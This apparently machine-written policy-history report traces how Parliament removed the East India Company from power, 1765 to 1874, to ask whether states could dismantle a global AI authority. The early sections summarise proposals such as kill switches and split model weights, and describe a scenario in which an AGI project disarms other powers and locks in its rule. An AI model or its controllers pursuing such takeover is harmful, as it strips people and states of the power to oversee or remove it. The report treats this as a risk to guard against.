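# How armed chartered companies and occupation authorities were ended, and what this shows about removing a global AI authority

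## Governing bodies that were not states, and the question of removing them

Several bodies in modern history have commanded soldiers, collected taxes and governed territory without being states. The British and Dutch East India Companies did so for their shareholders, under charters from their home countries. After the Second World War the victorious Allies governed Japan, Germany and Austria through occupation authorities, and in 1999 the United Nations took over the government of East Timor and Kosovo. Most of these bodies later lost their power to govern, through means that included an act of parliament, a bankruptcy, a sale and a peace treaty. Their endings bear on whether states that create a body strong enough to control advanced AI everywhere could later take its power away.

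No global AI authority exists, and the governments that would have to create one disagree about whether they want it. At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reports that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had just urged binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China backed them. President Donald Trump rejected international oversight outright in his own speech. A day later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, asked the Security Council for safeguards. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control did not justify a "new global governance structure",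 according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

Even the people asking for controls mostly asked for less than a governing body. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted common standards for testing models. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called on each country to license AI companies itself. Researchers have produced the detailed designs for a global AI authority, meaning an international body that would control the most advanced AI or hold a monopoly on it.

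### What a global AI authority would be

Some of these designs would leave companies and states to build AI but set up a body to license what they may build and inspect their work. The literature review *International AI Institutions* collects many proposals of this kind, a good part of them modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The proposed powers vary widely. Sam Altman of OpenAI and his co-authors proposed an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted a "global watchdog agency" with lawful authority to halt illicit attempts at AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do essentially all the work that people can do). Turchin and colleagues proposed a control agency under the United Nations and described it as "functionally equivalent to a world government".

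*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the licensing body a full set of rules. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until someone can show how to build it safely. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checking. The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The agreement would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000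 worth of hardware in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, so a limit on computation alone would soon have little effect. The agreement would therefore restrict some research as well.

Under this plan, inspectors would check compliance and the member states would enforce it. The members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a forbidden project. The authority as sketched would therefore have no army, and any force behind it would belong to the United States, China and the other members.

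Other designs are for a joint project that builds AGI itself. They generally require all frontier AI development to happen inside the project, according to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out an unusually concrete version, though it concedes that the specifics are almost certainly off. Nine founding countries would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, contract the work out to one or more AI companies, and ban all other frontier training in their territory. Other countries that agreed to stop frontier training would get a share of the equity and cheap, restricted access to the models. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

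The United States would hold 52% of the votes in this project, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals and values to train into the models, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought adds two physical safeguards in case the United States tries to keep the finished AGI for itself. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders.

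Critics fear that a global authority, once in place, might never end. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the machinery needed to enforce a worldwide pause would raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny" to an unacceptable level. Scher and colleagues grant that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and they suggest narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. Their agreement has no end date and would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. Their main reply to critics is that, without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people could control it. That may be a good reason to prefer the authority to the alternative, but it does not explain how to dismantle the authority afterwards.

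A joint project raises a further worry because it would own the technology. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how such a project could take power. Its board would by default decide what its AGI obeys. If that AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to raise an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project could then choose whether to hand power back. Forethought does not predict that this will happen. The outcome depends on how fast and for how long AI improves and how far the project can manage without outsiders, and nobody can rule it out on present evidence. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues more generally that AGI could keep an institution stable for far longer than any has yet lasted.

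### Terms

A chartered company holds trading rights, and sometimes governing rights, that a state has granted by charter. This report covers those that kept armed forces and ruled territory. The best known is the English (later British) East India Company, founded in 1600. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), a research note based on the records of 16,740 of the Company's meetings, traces the growth of its powers. The founding charter let the Company make laws and punish offenders. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers, and from 1677 it could mint money.

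Historians call a chartered company a company-state when it taxes, runs courts, makes treaties and wages war as a state does. The East India Company had certainly become one by 1765, when it began taxing ten million people in Bengal, about twice the population of England.

An occupation authority is the body through which victorious states govern a defeated or liberated country, such as the Allied headquarters in Tokyo that directed Japan's government after 1945. A transitional administration is a United Nations mission that temporarily holds legislative and executive power in a territory, as the mission in East Timor did from 1999 until independence in 2002.

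Each of these bodies had a principal, the state or group of states that gave it its powers and its orders. For the mission in East Timor, this was the United Nations, acting through the Security Council. For the East India Company, it was in law the Crown, and later Parliament as well. But after the conquest of Bengal, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, the Company's directors in London and its officials in India came to treat sovereignty as something the Company held by right, and no longer as a privilege on loan.

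Removal means taking governing power from a body, whether or not the body survives. The East India Company, for example, lost the administration of India in 1858 but continued to exist as a company until 1874. A successor is whoever takes over the removed body's powers, staff, debts and soldiers, which in India was the British government.

### The superior-force condition

There is a short argument that nobody could remove a global AI authority. Its first premise is that states could remove the East India Companies and the occupation authorities only because someone above those bodies held greater force. Its second is that nobody would hold greater force than a body in control of the most advanced AI. The historical cases can test the first premise, the superior-force condition.

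Forethought makes a similar argument when comparing who might build AGI first. It considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because the company's home government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can seize it if it grows too strong. A government-run project has no government above it to do this. Other countries might still restrain it by threatening war or withholding parts that chipmakers need, but that becomes harder if the project is a consortium, which would combine its members' power and might contain the whole chip supply chain.

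"Greater force" can mean at least three things here, and they need not go together.

If the condition is a claim about battle, it means that the principal could have beaten the body's forces in the field. Total troop numbers are a poor guide to this, because an army at home had to be shipped overseas before it could fight, and the voyage from Europe to Asia took about five months in the early modern period. The East India Company also had a larger military force than England by 1800, according to the figures in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*. A historian who defends the battle reading usually has to argue about how wars that never happened would have turned out.

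A principal that would lose a battle might still be able to remove the body by cutting off its money, recruits, equipment or legal standing. On the supply reading, this ability is superior force. Legal standing matters because a company without a valid charter may find that nobody will lend to it or honour its contracts. Bodies vary widely in how vulnerable they are. A mission funded by member states can run out of money within a budget cycle, while a company with its own land tax may hold out for years. For AI, Forethought suggests that chip-producing countries could similarly threaten to withhold processors, or the lithography machines used to make them, from the United States if it tried to build AGI alone. In Forethought's design, those countries become founding members, so insiders would hold this power.

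On the obedience reading, the principal may not need to fight or starve anyone, because the body's own soldiers and officials would change masters if the principal ordered them to. Their obedience depends on who commissioned the officers, whose subjects they were, who paid their pensions and what they stood to lose under a new employer. An occupation authority that relies on national regiments is poorly placed to resist removal from the start, since the regiments already answer to governments at home. For a body that used AI systems in place of soldiers and clerks, the question would be whose instructions those systems follow.

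The implications for a global AI authority depend on what made removal possible in the past. If removal always required the ability to win a battle, no one could remove an AI authority with a decisive military lead. If it depended on supply, the question becomes who controls the authority's chips, electricity and money. If it depended on obedience, military strength might not matter, because a stronger body would hand its principal a stronger force.

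The condition is also easy to defend against any counterexample. If a company sells its territory, or an occupier signs a treaty and leaves, one can always say that it must have known it would lose a fight. Obedience is especially hard to judge in hindsight, because soldiers who switched allegiance look as though they were always going to. The useful evidence therefore dates from before the removal, such as mutinies, refused orders, unpaid bills and a principal's own estimates of what it could enforce. The strongest counterexample would be a body that gave up power to a principal too weak to fight it, cut off its money or supplies, or command its men.

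### What to look for in each case

Five facts about each body make the cases comparable.

- Who could legally end it. One parliament can act alone, while several governments may each have to agree. Even a single sovereign could find its hands tied: neither Crown nor Parliament could simply revoke the powers in the East India Company's charter, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*.
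- Who paid its soldiers and who commanded them. The paymaster and the commander were not always the same, and a gap between them shows where obedience might have failed.
- What the principal or the successor paid it to go. Compensation to shareholders, assumed debts and guaranteed pensions all count. A high price may mean that the principal could not compel the body to leave, but it may also mean only that the principal respected property or that the shareholders had friends in parliament.
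- Who took over. A removal that moves an army from one master to another is a different event from one that sends the soldiers home.
- How long it took. The answer depends on where one starts the clock. Parliament bailed out the East India Company and tightened its oversight in 1773, and the British government took over India in 1858, eighty-five years later. In the scenario that worries Forethought, other powers would have to check an AI project quickly or lose the chance.

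## How Parliament gained control of the British East India Company, 1765 to 1853

From 1767, Parliament required the East India Company to make a yearly payment, and later to hand over copies of its letters. It then took final authority over the Company's policy, and after that ended its trade. By 1853 the Company governed India only until Parliament decided otherwise. Parliament never sent troops against the Company, whose army grew over the same period from about 18,000 men to well over 150,000.

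### A trading company acquires Bengal

By 1690 the Company had a trading post at Calcutta, in Bengal. In 1717 it negotiated a trade licence with the Mughal emperor, and within a decade Bengal's exports made up 70% of the Company's trade. The Mughals were overlords of much of India, though provinces such as Bengal increasingly ran their own affairs under governors called nawabs. Bengal's nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, besieged Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive, leading the Company's forces, retook it in January 1757 and won control of the province at the Battle of Plassey that June.

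For some years the Company governed Bengal through a figurehead nawab. Clive told the directors that the Company would get all the revenue anyway, and that keeping a nawab would avoid trouble with other Europeans, who might not accept a trading company as ruler. In 1764 the Company defeated the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, and his allies at Buxar, where about 7,000 of its troops beat nearly 40,000, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. It then demanded the diwani, the right to collect Bengal's taxes, as its prize (Welsch 2022, *The Company's Sword*). The emperor granted it in 1765. In 1769 Clive told Parliament that the Company was sovereign over a country larger than France and Spain together, and had an army of 50,000.

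### How large the army was

The Company kept separate armies in Bengal, Madras and Bombay, which together grew from 18,230 men in 1763 to 154,500 in 1805, according to figures in the encyclopedia article *Indian Army*. Welsch likewise gives a little over 150,000 for 1805. The historian William Dalrymple, in an essay that DT Next published in 2026, gives 200,000 men by 1803, roughly twice the size of the standing British Army. Both the number and the ratio look too high for that date. A total of 200,000 fits the 1820s better, since a textbook from NIOS, India's open-schooling institute, gives it for 1824.

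Britain's army was also larger than the ratio implies. In March 1804 the Secretary at War reported 23,324 regular cavalry, 130,167 infantry and 14,242 artillerymen to the House of Commons, according to a handwritten copy transcribed in FromThePage's *State of the Military Force of England in March 1804*. The total was nearly 168,000 regulars, plus almost 100,000 militia. Welsch still calls the Company's army larger, so it is probably safest to say the two were about equal in size. Britain was at war with Napoleon in 1804. In 1792, before the French wars, its army had only about 40,000 men, so a ratio of two to one is much more plausible for peacetime.

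Britain would have found it very hard to beat the Company's army in India even if the two armies had been the same size, because the voyage was long and Britain needed its regulars in Europe. Most of the Company's soldiers were sepoys, Indians recruited locally, and European officers made up only 1 or 2% of the force.

### What Parliament could reach in London

The Company's power was in India, but its owners and managers were in England. The directors met three times a week in London, and for much of the eighteenth century the head office in Leadenhall Street had as few as 35 staff. The shareholders' votes and dividends depended on English law, which Parliament could change. In 1773, for example, Parliament changed how often the shareholders elected directors, arguing that yearly elections made the directors weak.

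The trading monopoly also had to be enforced in England. In the 1680s the Company had the Admiralty stop the ship of an unlicensed trader, Thomas Sandys, on the Thames, and then won its case against him. The court ruled for the Company on the ground that the King alone had power over the trade, which made the monopoly a royal favour. But the judgment ended with a remark the Company could use later, that nearly a century of possession "will in time give a right".

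The Company also received military help from the Crown. Its founding charter let it use the Crown's ships in war. The Crown lent it regiments from 1753, usually at the Company's expense, and Crown forces fought alongside the Company's against the French in India in the war of 1756 to 1763. In return for this help, the Crown claimed a say in the Company's policy. In 1769 it asked the Company to give the commander of a royal ship a vote on its councils in India. The directors refused, but let him join discussions of war and peace whenever the King's forces were involved.

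Parliament had less success controlling the Company's recruitment. It passed laws limiting how the Company could recruit in Britain, because the British Army wanted the same men. The Company responded by hiring more Indians, along with Irishmen and Germans, which made its army less dependent on Britain.

Britain depended on the Company too. Customs duties on its imports at one time supplied a tenth of the Exchequer's revenue, and about 40% of members of the Commons owned its stock, by Dalrymple's account. Many of them would have lost money if the Company failed, which helps explain why Parliament moved slowly and usually left the dividend alone.

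### The payment of 1767 and the bailout of 1773

Parliament and the Company first quarrelled over the taxes of Bengal. In 1767 the directors separated these from the Company's trading profits and claimed that the public had no right to a share of the taxes. Parliament opened an inquiry. Lord Chatham argued that Bengal belonged in law to the Crown, while Edmund Burke, then a supporter of the Company, worried that ministers were attacking its chartered privileges. The two sides settled without deciding who owned the province. The Company agreed to pay £400,000 a year, and Parliament did not press its claim to the revenue.

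Within three years the Company could no longer pay. It had spent heavily on wars, its officials were corrupt, and Dutch smugglers had taken its tea trade in America. A famine in Bengal killed perhaps a fifth of the population, and Dalrymple says the Company's negligence made it worse. In 1772 a banking crisis spread through Britain, and by autumn the directors were asking the government for a loan.

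The Company had borrowed from the government before without accepting oversight, but this time the prime minister, Lord North, attached conditions. The Commons voted by a wide margin that all territory conquered by British subjects belonged to the Crown, and Parliament resolved that the Company's civil and military powers "of right belong to the State". The directors answered that they would rather refuse the money. They most resisted giving up their right to appoint officials, because a letter to India and its reply took ten months, long enough for an official there to start and finish a war. In the end the state lent £1.4 million and Parliament passed the Regulating Act.

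Under the bill printed with its amendments in Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act*, a governor-general and four councillors would run Bengal for five years. During that time only the King could remove them, and only at the directors' request. They could stop Madras and Bombay from starting most wars. Within fourteen days of receiving letters from India, the directors had to send the Treasury copies of anything about revenue and a Secretary of State copies of anything about civil or military affairs. The King would appoint judges to a new court in Calcutta. After the five years, the directors would regain the power to choose and dismiss the governor-general.

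North dropped the question of who owned Bengal, and the Act kept the Company's monopoly, the main channel through which Indian wealth reached Britain. But ministers would now see the Company's correspondence, and the Company had accepted new rules from Parliament because it had run out of cash.

### The Company's claim to rule in its own right

During these disputes the directors began to describe their powers differently. Swati Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* traces this change through meeting records from 1678 to 1795. Because directors seldom used the word "sovereignty", the study also looks for claims to "rights". It counts how often such claims came up as an item of business at directors' meetings from 1750 to 1775. The count rose around peace negotiations with the French and Dutch companies, rose again after the grant of the diwani,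 and peaked in 1773.

The directors also went from defending their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" in 1698, when Parliament was about to charter a rival, to speaking only of rights in 1773. Srivastava traces the Company's belief in its own sovereignty to its wars and the treaties that ended them, because each negotiation with an Indian ruler or a European rival forced the Company to explain what it was entitled to.

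The Company's officials, at least in Calcutta, probably believed in the rights they claimed, because they also claimed them in India, where Parliament was not the audience. In 1785 the council in Bengal assured the Maratha ruler Mahadji Shinde that a new Act of Parliament did nothing to weaken its "actual authority". The peak in 1773 may still have been tactical, since a company fighting a hostile bill will claim every right its lawyers can find, whatever its directors privately believe.

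It was of limited use in London. The directors' petition still asked for "the benefit of the Law of the Land", and Parliament could change that law. The directors had no other court to go to, and they did not threaten to govern Bengal without a charter.

### Warren Hastings

The case of Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, showed that the settlement of 1773 could do little to restrain a determined man in Calcutta. In June 1782 Parliament called on the Company's directors to remove him for unlawfully imprisoning the raja of Benares, and in August they agreed. Meanwhile Hastings was gaining ground in a war against the Marathas that the Company had nearly lost. In October the directors reversed their decision, saying it would be wrong to dismiss or undermine their chief servants "at a period so critical".

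Hastings wrote to the directors the following March, after hearing of the first vote. He said his authority had for a time been "wholly destroyed", but an "irregular" one had replaced it, resting on a public belief that some unseen influence supported him. He did not name the source of that influence, but Srivastava infers from the rest of the letter that he meant his victories and his local knowledge. Hastings was boasting, and he wanted the directors to feel ungrateful. Still, the letter is a governor's own account of staying in power after his superiors had voted to dismiss him, and it is some of the best evidence in this history that removal could fail. The legal power to dismiss him existed, but the directors would not use it in the middle of a war he was conducting.

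Their refusal led Parliament to pass the India Act of 1784, which set up six Commissioners for the Affairs of India, known as the Board of Control, to supervise the Company's government. The Company would go on running India, but the British government was meant to have the final say. Parliament also forbade the Company to pursue "schemes of conquest and extension of dominion".

The ban on conquest failed. The Company fought Mysore twice more before 1800 and the Sikhs in the 1840s, and by the mid-1850s it governed two-thirds of the subcontinent. In 1784, Hastings had found a way around similar orders from the directors to stay out of quarrels among the "Country Powers", the Indian states. He intervened in Delhi, arguing that the Mughal emperor was too weak to count as a Country Power.

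Hastings left in February 1785, at his own request, and the directors thanked him unanimously. Burke, who had turned against the Company, persuaded the Commons to impeach him. The trial in the House of Lords opened in February 1788 and lasted seven years. Much of it concerned the source of Hastings's powers. Hastings had claimed that the Company's rights over Benares rested on Mughal custom, not on any Act of Parliament. Burke replied that Parliament had never given anyone absolute power and that no country would. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795.

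Parliament failed to remove Warren Hastings from office and then failed to convict him. Srivastava thinks the trial still mattered because it publicised the Company's abuses and made its officials answer to Parliament in public. That is plausible, although the Board of Control had already existed for four years when the trial began and did not depend on the verdict.

### Officers who would not obey

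The Company's European officers troubled ministers and directors for longer than Hastings did. In 1776 a group of officers and officials overthrew the governor of Madras, Lord Pigot. In 1809 more than 90% of the white officers in the Company's southern territories mutinied against another governor, George Barlow, and fought a pitched battle with royal dragoons and cavalry from Mysore. Barlow appealed directly to the sepoys, bypassing their officers. Many officers considered this a greater danger to British rule than the mutiny, and Barlow lost his post.

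The mutiny most relevant to Parliament's control came in 1796, after the British state had spent decades planning to merge the Company's army into its own. *The role of the Indian Army* (Ingram, 1973) quotes a remark by Henry Dundas, the minister in charge of Indian affairs, that he saw no good reason to protect India with different troops from those that protected the rest of the empire. He expected the Company to go on paying for the troops as long as it kept India's taxes. Garrisons across India mutinied, and both the directors and the ministers gave up the plan. The Company was still appointing its own European officers in 1853.

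Peers's *Between Mars and Mammon* finds the same pattern in the following decades. Officials in London worried about the army's cost and independence but only partly succeeded in restraining it. Lord Bentinck, a governor-general famous for his reforms, finally conceded that Britain depended on the army.

These mutinies are evidence against the idea that whoever controls a company's directors also controls its soldiers. The officers were protecting their pay, perquisites and standing, and they rebelled against the Company's governors as readily as against the government's plans. The mutinies therefore do not show that the officers would have fought for the Company against Parliament. A new authority that left their pay, perquisites and standing alone might have had little trouble with them.

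### Charters with an end date

Parliament had a more dependable hold on the Company through its charter, which expired every twenty years. The *East India Company Act 1793* renewed the trading monopoly for twenty years from March 1794 and let the Company keep its territories for the same term. After that, Parliament could end the monopoly by giving three years' notice. The Act also continued the Board of Control, which supervised the Company and whose members served at the King's pleasure. The Company had to pay the Board's salaries and expenses, up to £16,000 a year. The Act did not settle who owned the territories, which the Company held "without Prejudice to the Claims of the Publick" or its own.

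Before the state could end the monopoly, it had to repay an old debt to the Company. On 4 April 1811 the Chancellor of the Exchequer moved that the Commons give notice of repaying the outstanding £1,207,559 in April 1814, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Members treated this as routine. One recalled that Pitt had given the same notice in 1791 and renewed the charter two years later. According to Hansard, when the next notice fell due in 1831, the minister proposed it as a matter of course and left open whether to renew the charter.

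Even routine notices changed the bargaining between Parliament and the Company. An ordinary law stays in force until Parliament votes to repeal it, but the Company needed Parliament to vote to renew its charter every twenty years, and each time Parliament could ask for something in return. Parliament's threat to let the charter lapse was limited because Britain would then have had to find another way to govern India. Parliament therefore renewed the Company's right to govern each time but took away other privileges.

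In 1813 Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India but let it keep its monopoly on trade with China. In 1833 Parliament ended the China and tea monopolies and told the Company to close its commercial business, according to Ilbert's *The Government of India*, a digest of the law. The Company could govern for another twenty years, but under the *Government of India Act, 1833*, it held its territories in trust for the Crown and gave up any claim to profit from them except a dividend for its shareholders.

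The dividend was £630,000 a year, or £12.6 million over the twenty years, and it came from Indian taxes. Some shareholders objected to making the people of India pay it, but they were outvoted. The 1833 Act's full title in the official record describes the law as an "Arrangement" with the Company, and the law was a bargain as well as a command. Shareholders gave up a business that might have failed without its monopoly and received a fixed income. After that, they had much less reason to care who governed India, as long as they were still paid.

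The *Charter Act 1853*, the last renewal, set no fixed term. The Company would govern in trust for the Crown "until Parliament shall otherwise provide", so Parliament no longer had to wait for a charter to expire before ending Company rule. Parliament also took away the directors' power to hand out civil posts in India, which had been one of the main rewards of being a director, and opened the civil service to competition. Parliament ended Company rule in 1858, after the great rebellion of the previous year, and the preamble to *An Act for the better Government of India* recited the terms of 1853.

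### Parliament and the Mughal emperor

The Crown, and later Parliament, gave the Company its charter, while the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II gave it the right to tax Bengal. The Company was willing to use one source of authority against the other. As early as the seventeenth century, its directors told their agents to take Mughal grants in the Company's name rather than the English nation's, so that the Company's government would have jurisdiction in Asia instead of England's. In the inquiry of 1767, a committee faced the same problem when it asked who could claim Bengal, since the emperor, not the Crown, had granted its revenues.

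Emperor Shah Alam's formal claim was at least as good as Parliament's, but he could not take the grant back. He had made it after losing a battle, and it gave the Company the taxes that might have paid for another army. The Company recruited its Bengal sepoys largely from Awadh, where the local nawabs had built up a supply of peasant soldiers for themselves. By 1784 Shah Alam depended on the Marathas to protect his throne. He had no power over the Company's directors or shareholders, who lived in England, and the Company did not need him to lend it money or renew its rights.

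Parliament would also have found it very hard to defeat the Company's army in India. But it could refuse the Company a loan, let its charter expire or open its trade to competitors, and the people these measures would hurt lived within reach of British courts. This difference supports the supply reading of the superior-force condition, which holds that a principal can remove a body by cutting off what it needs. It also shows that a legal right to revoke a body's power is of little use without leverage of this kind.

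The comparison has one serious weakness, which is that Shah Alam had already lost a war to the Company when he made his grant, whereas Parliament never fought one. Britain also had the Royal Navy, and the directors must have known that it could block their goods from reaching London by sea. They gave way in disputes over money and charters, so their response to a blockade was never tested.

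## The end of the East India Company's rule and the transfer of its army, 1857 to 1874

In early 1857 soldiers of the Company's Bengal Army heard that the paper cartridges for their new Enfield rifles were greased with beef tallow, which would offend Hindus, or pork lard, which would offend Muslims. Many had older resentments too, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a military history by Kaushik Roy. In April, 85 cavalrymen at Meerut refused their cartridges, and a court martial sentenced them to up to ten years' hard labour. Their comrades mutinied on 10 May. By the next day the revolt had reached Delhi, where the rebels took the Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah Zafar, as their sovereign.

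The Bengal Army then had 137,571 Indian soldiers and 21,432 British ones, according to FIBIS's *Indian Mutiny*, a guide for family historians. The rebellion hardly affected the regiments of Madras and Bombay. The Company's own European regiments fought beside the Queen's troops, for example on General Havelock's march to Cawnpore. British forces retook Delhi in September, and in November Sir Colin Campbell fought his way through to the besieged garrison at Lucknow.

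Britain also sent more reinforcements to India than ever before. By November 1858, nearly 100,000 of the Queen's troops were in India, at sea or under orders to sail, according to Dodd's history of the revolt. Only about 8,000 of the old Bengal Army's 120,000 sepoys stayed in service, according to Scalar's *Composition of the British Army after the Mutiny*. That figure may be a little low, since a member of the Commons counted fifteen of the army's regiments still serving in 1860.

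When Company rule ended in 1858, the Crown could probably have beaten the Company's forces in India, perhaps for the first time. The case is therefore a poor test of whether Parliament needed that military advantage. It is more useful to look at what the two sides argued about and whether ministers expected the Company to resist.

### The bill and the petition

The Company began its defence before Parliament had seen a bill. Ministers had told the directors what they intended, and the directors asked John Stuart Mill, the philosopher and one of their senior officials, to write a petition. It reached the Commons on 9 February 1858 and the Lords two days later.

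According to the summary in Hansard, Mill first complained that ministers had held no inquiry and given no reasons, whereas Parliament had always held careful inquiries before renewing the Company's powers, most recently in 1853. He also argued that the Company had laid the foundations of an empire at no cost to the Treasury, while Parliament's direct control had lost Britain the American colonies. The Victorian Web quotes his claim that critics wanted to abolish the Company for being "too forbearing and considerate towards the natives". He replied that the Company's refusal to interfere with religion had worked, because India's princes and most of its people had stayed loyal during the mutiny.

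Mill expected the council that would replace the directors to give a minister's decisions the appearance of expert approval without being able to stop them. In the text that Litres reprints, he wrote that a new body could not inherit the authority that the Company drew from its age and history.

The procedural complaint was fair, but it gave the Company no legal protection, because the Act of 1853 let it govern only until Parliament decided otherwise. The claim about cost also left out the bailout of 1773. Mill wrote the petition as the Company's advocate, so it is hard to know how much of it he would have endorsed as a private citizen.

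On 12 February 1858, Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, introduced a bill to transfer the government of India from the Company to the Crown. According to Hansard, he objected to the "double Government", in which the Company's directors and the Board of Control both had to approve letters to India. Drafts went between their offices by cab, sometimes more than once. The directors could also recall a governor-general, yet they answered to their shareholders and not to Parliament. Palmerston said many of those shareholders knew nothing about India except what candidates for the board told them. He said he had no hostility to the Company, and he did not accuse it of misconduct.

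Critics thought it reckless to change the government of India during a rebellion. Palmerston answered that a slow system did the most harm in a crisis, and that Britain had reorganised its military departments in the middle of the Crimean War. He expected the Queen's name to impress Indian rulers as much as "a large reinforcement of troops". He thought the Company's power in India had always depended on people knowing that the British Empire backed it. He promised that nothing would change within India except the signature on the next letter from London.

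The Company's strongest reply came from Colonel Sykes, a director for nearly eighteen years. He told the Commons that in 1857 the directors had prepared 1,621 draft letters to India, and that the Board had altered only 140 of them, often just in wording. Drafts that the directors held back for further discussion waited seven or eight days on average. Sykes took this as proof that the directors governed well and caused little delay. But by his own account, officials usually sent a draft to the Board for an informal opinion before the directors' committees saw it, so his count would leave out many of the Board's changes.

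Sykes also explained that the Board itself wrote the orders on war and peace, and the directors merely signed them. As chairman, he had signed the order sending an expedition to the Persian Gulf. Hansard records this as part of his defence of the Company, since it meant that ministers alone were responsible for its recent wars. It also shows how much power the Company had already lost by 1858, since the state had long decided where the army fought and did not have to win control of its campaigns that year.

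On 18 February the Commons voted 318 to 173 to allow the bill to be introduced, according to The Spectator. The next day Palmerston lost a vote on an unrelated bill about conspiracies to murder abroad, introduced after France complained that assassins were plotting in London. The Leader's *Imperial Parliament* reported his ministry's resignation on 22 February.

This might have saved the Company, because leading members of the new government had opposed the bill. But on 26 March Benjamin Disraeli, the government's leader in the Commons, asked leave to introduce his own bill with the same purpose. According to Hansard, he still thought it had been unwise to weaken authority in India during a rebellion, but he argued that after the Commons' "disparaging decision" the Company could no longer cope with the danger. Warren Hastings had described a similar effect in 1783, when he lost his authority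 for a time after news of a vote to dismiss him. Disraeli also had a simpler motive, since his party lacked a majority and the Commons had just backed the change by 145 votes.

Disraeli's first bill failed, but a third bill became law. Palmerston withdrew his own bill in July. According to Hansard, many of its clauses had by then reappeared word for word in the government's bill. In a last request on 15 July, the Company petitioned the Lords to hear its lawyers. Lord Shaftesbury presented the petition but said he disagreed with it.

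Both main parties opposed the Company, so no one in Parliament could save it, and it resisted to the end with petitions and speeches. In his speech, Palmerston treated the Company's soldiers as men who might dislike a new employer, and he proposed to let them leave if they did. This offer suggests he did not fear that they would fight for the Company.

### How the Act transferred power

*An Act for the better Government of India* became law on 2 August 1858 and took effect thirty days later. Its first section ended the trust under which the Company had governed for the Crown. All the Company's territories and governing powers passed to the Queen. A Secretary of State took over the work of both the directors and the Board of Control, advised by a fifteen-member Council of India.

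Section 8 dealt with the possibility that the directors would obstruct the change by refusing to take part. It gave them fourteen days to choose seven of the fifteen councillors from among present and former directors. If they refused or did nothing, the Queen could choose seven directors herself within the next thirty days. If one of those men declined to serve, she could appoint someone else. The directors therefore had a reason to cooperate, because a boycott would lose them their influence over the new council and delay its formation by a month at most.

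Section 56 turned the Company's army and navy into the Queen's Indian forces. The men owed the Queen the same service they had owed the Company, for the same length of time and within the same territory. They kept their pay, pensions, allowances and prospects of promotion. The Act let the Crown set new terms only for people who joined later. Under Section 58, officials and officers in India stayed in their posts as if the Queen had appointed them, and kept their pension rights. The directors' old orders also remained in force until someone changed them.

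Creditors and shareholders were just as safe. The Crown took the Company's property along with its debts, and anyone with a Company contract could enforce it against the Secretary of State. Section 42 made the debts and the shareholders' dividend payable from the revenues of India "alone". Almost everyone who could have obstructed the transfer, in London or India, had a guarantee that they would lose little by it.

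The people of India, about 181 million by Sykes's figure, had no such protection. The Act gave them no vote and reserved no seat for them on the council. Most councillors had to have served or lived in India for ten years, which in practice favoured retired British officials. Indian taxes paid for the councillors' salaries of £1,200 a year each, the Secretary of State's salary, and compensation for clerks in London whose jobs disappeared. Parliament limited the use of Indian money for military operations beyond India's frontiers, but it kept the power to make exceptions.

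### The European soldiers' protest

In the previous century, the state's plans for the Company's army had failed because officers feared for their pay and standing. The Act addressed that fear by leaving both unchanged. This was not enough for the Company's European soldiers, most of whom were privates, because they also wanted a choice about whom they served.

In a speech in February 1858, Palmerston promised that soldiers who disliked the transfer would "in common justice" be "entitled to their discharge", but the Act contained no such right. On 1 November Lord Canning, the governor-general, read out the Queen's proclamation at Allahabad and congratulated four European cavalry regiments on joining the royal forces. Brereton's *The White Mutiny* points out that this was premature, because a royal commission was still debating the terms on which they would join.

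The men had enlisted with the Company, so they regarded the move to the Queen's service as a new enlistment and expected either the usual cash bounty or the chance to go home. The government's lawyers concluded that they had no legal claim to either, and the government refused both. In 1859 the soldiers began a protest that became known as the White Mutiny. Men of the 1st Bengal European Light Cavalry, for example, kept standing guard but refused to turn out for parade.

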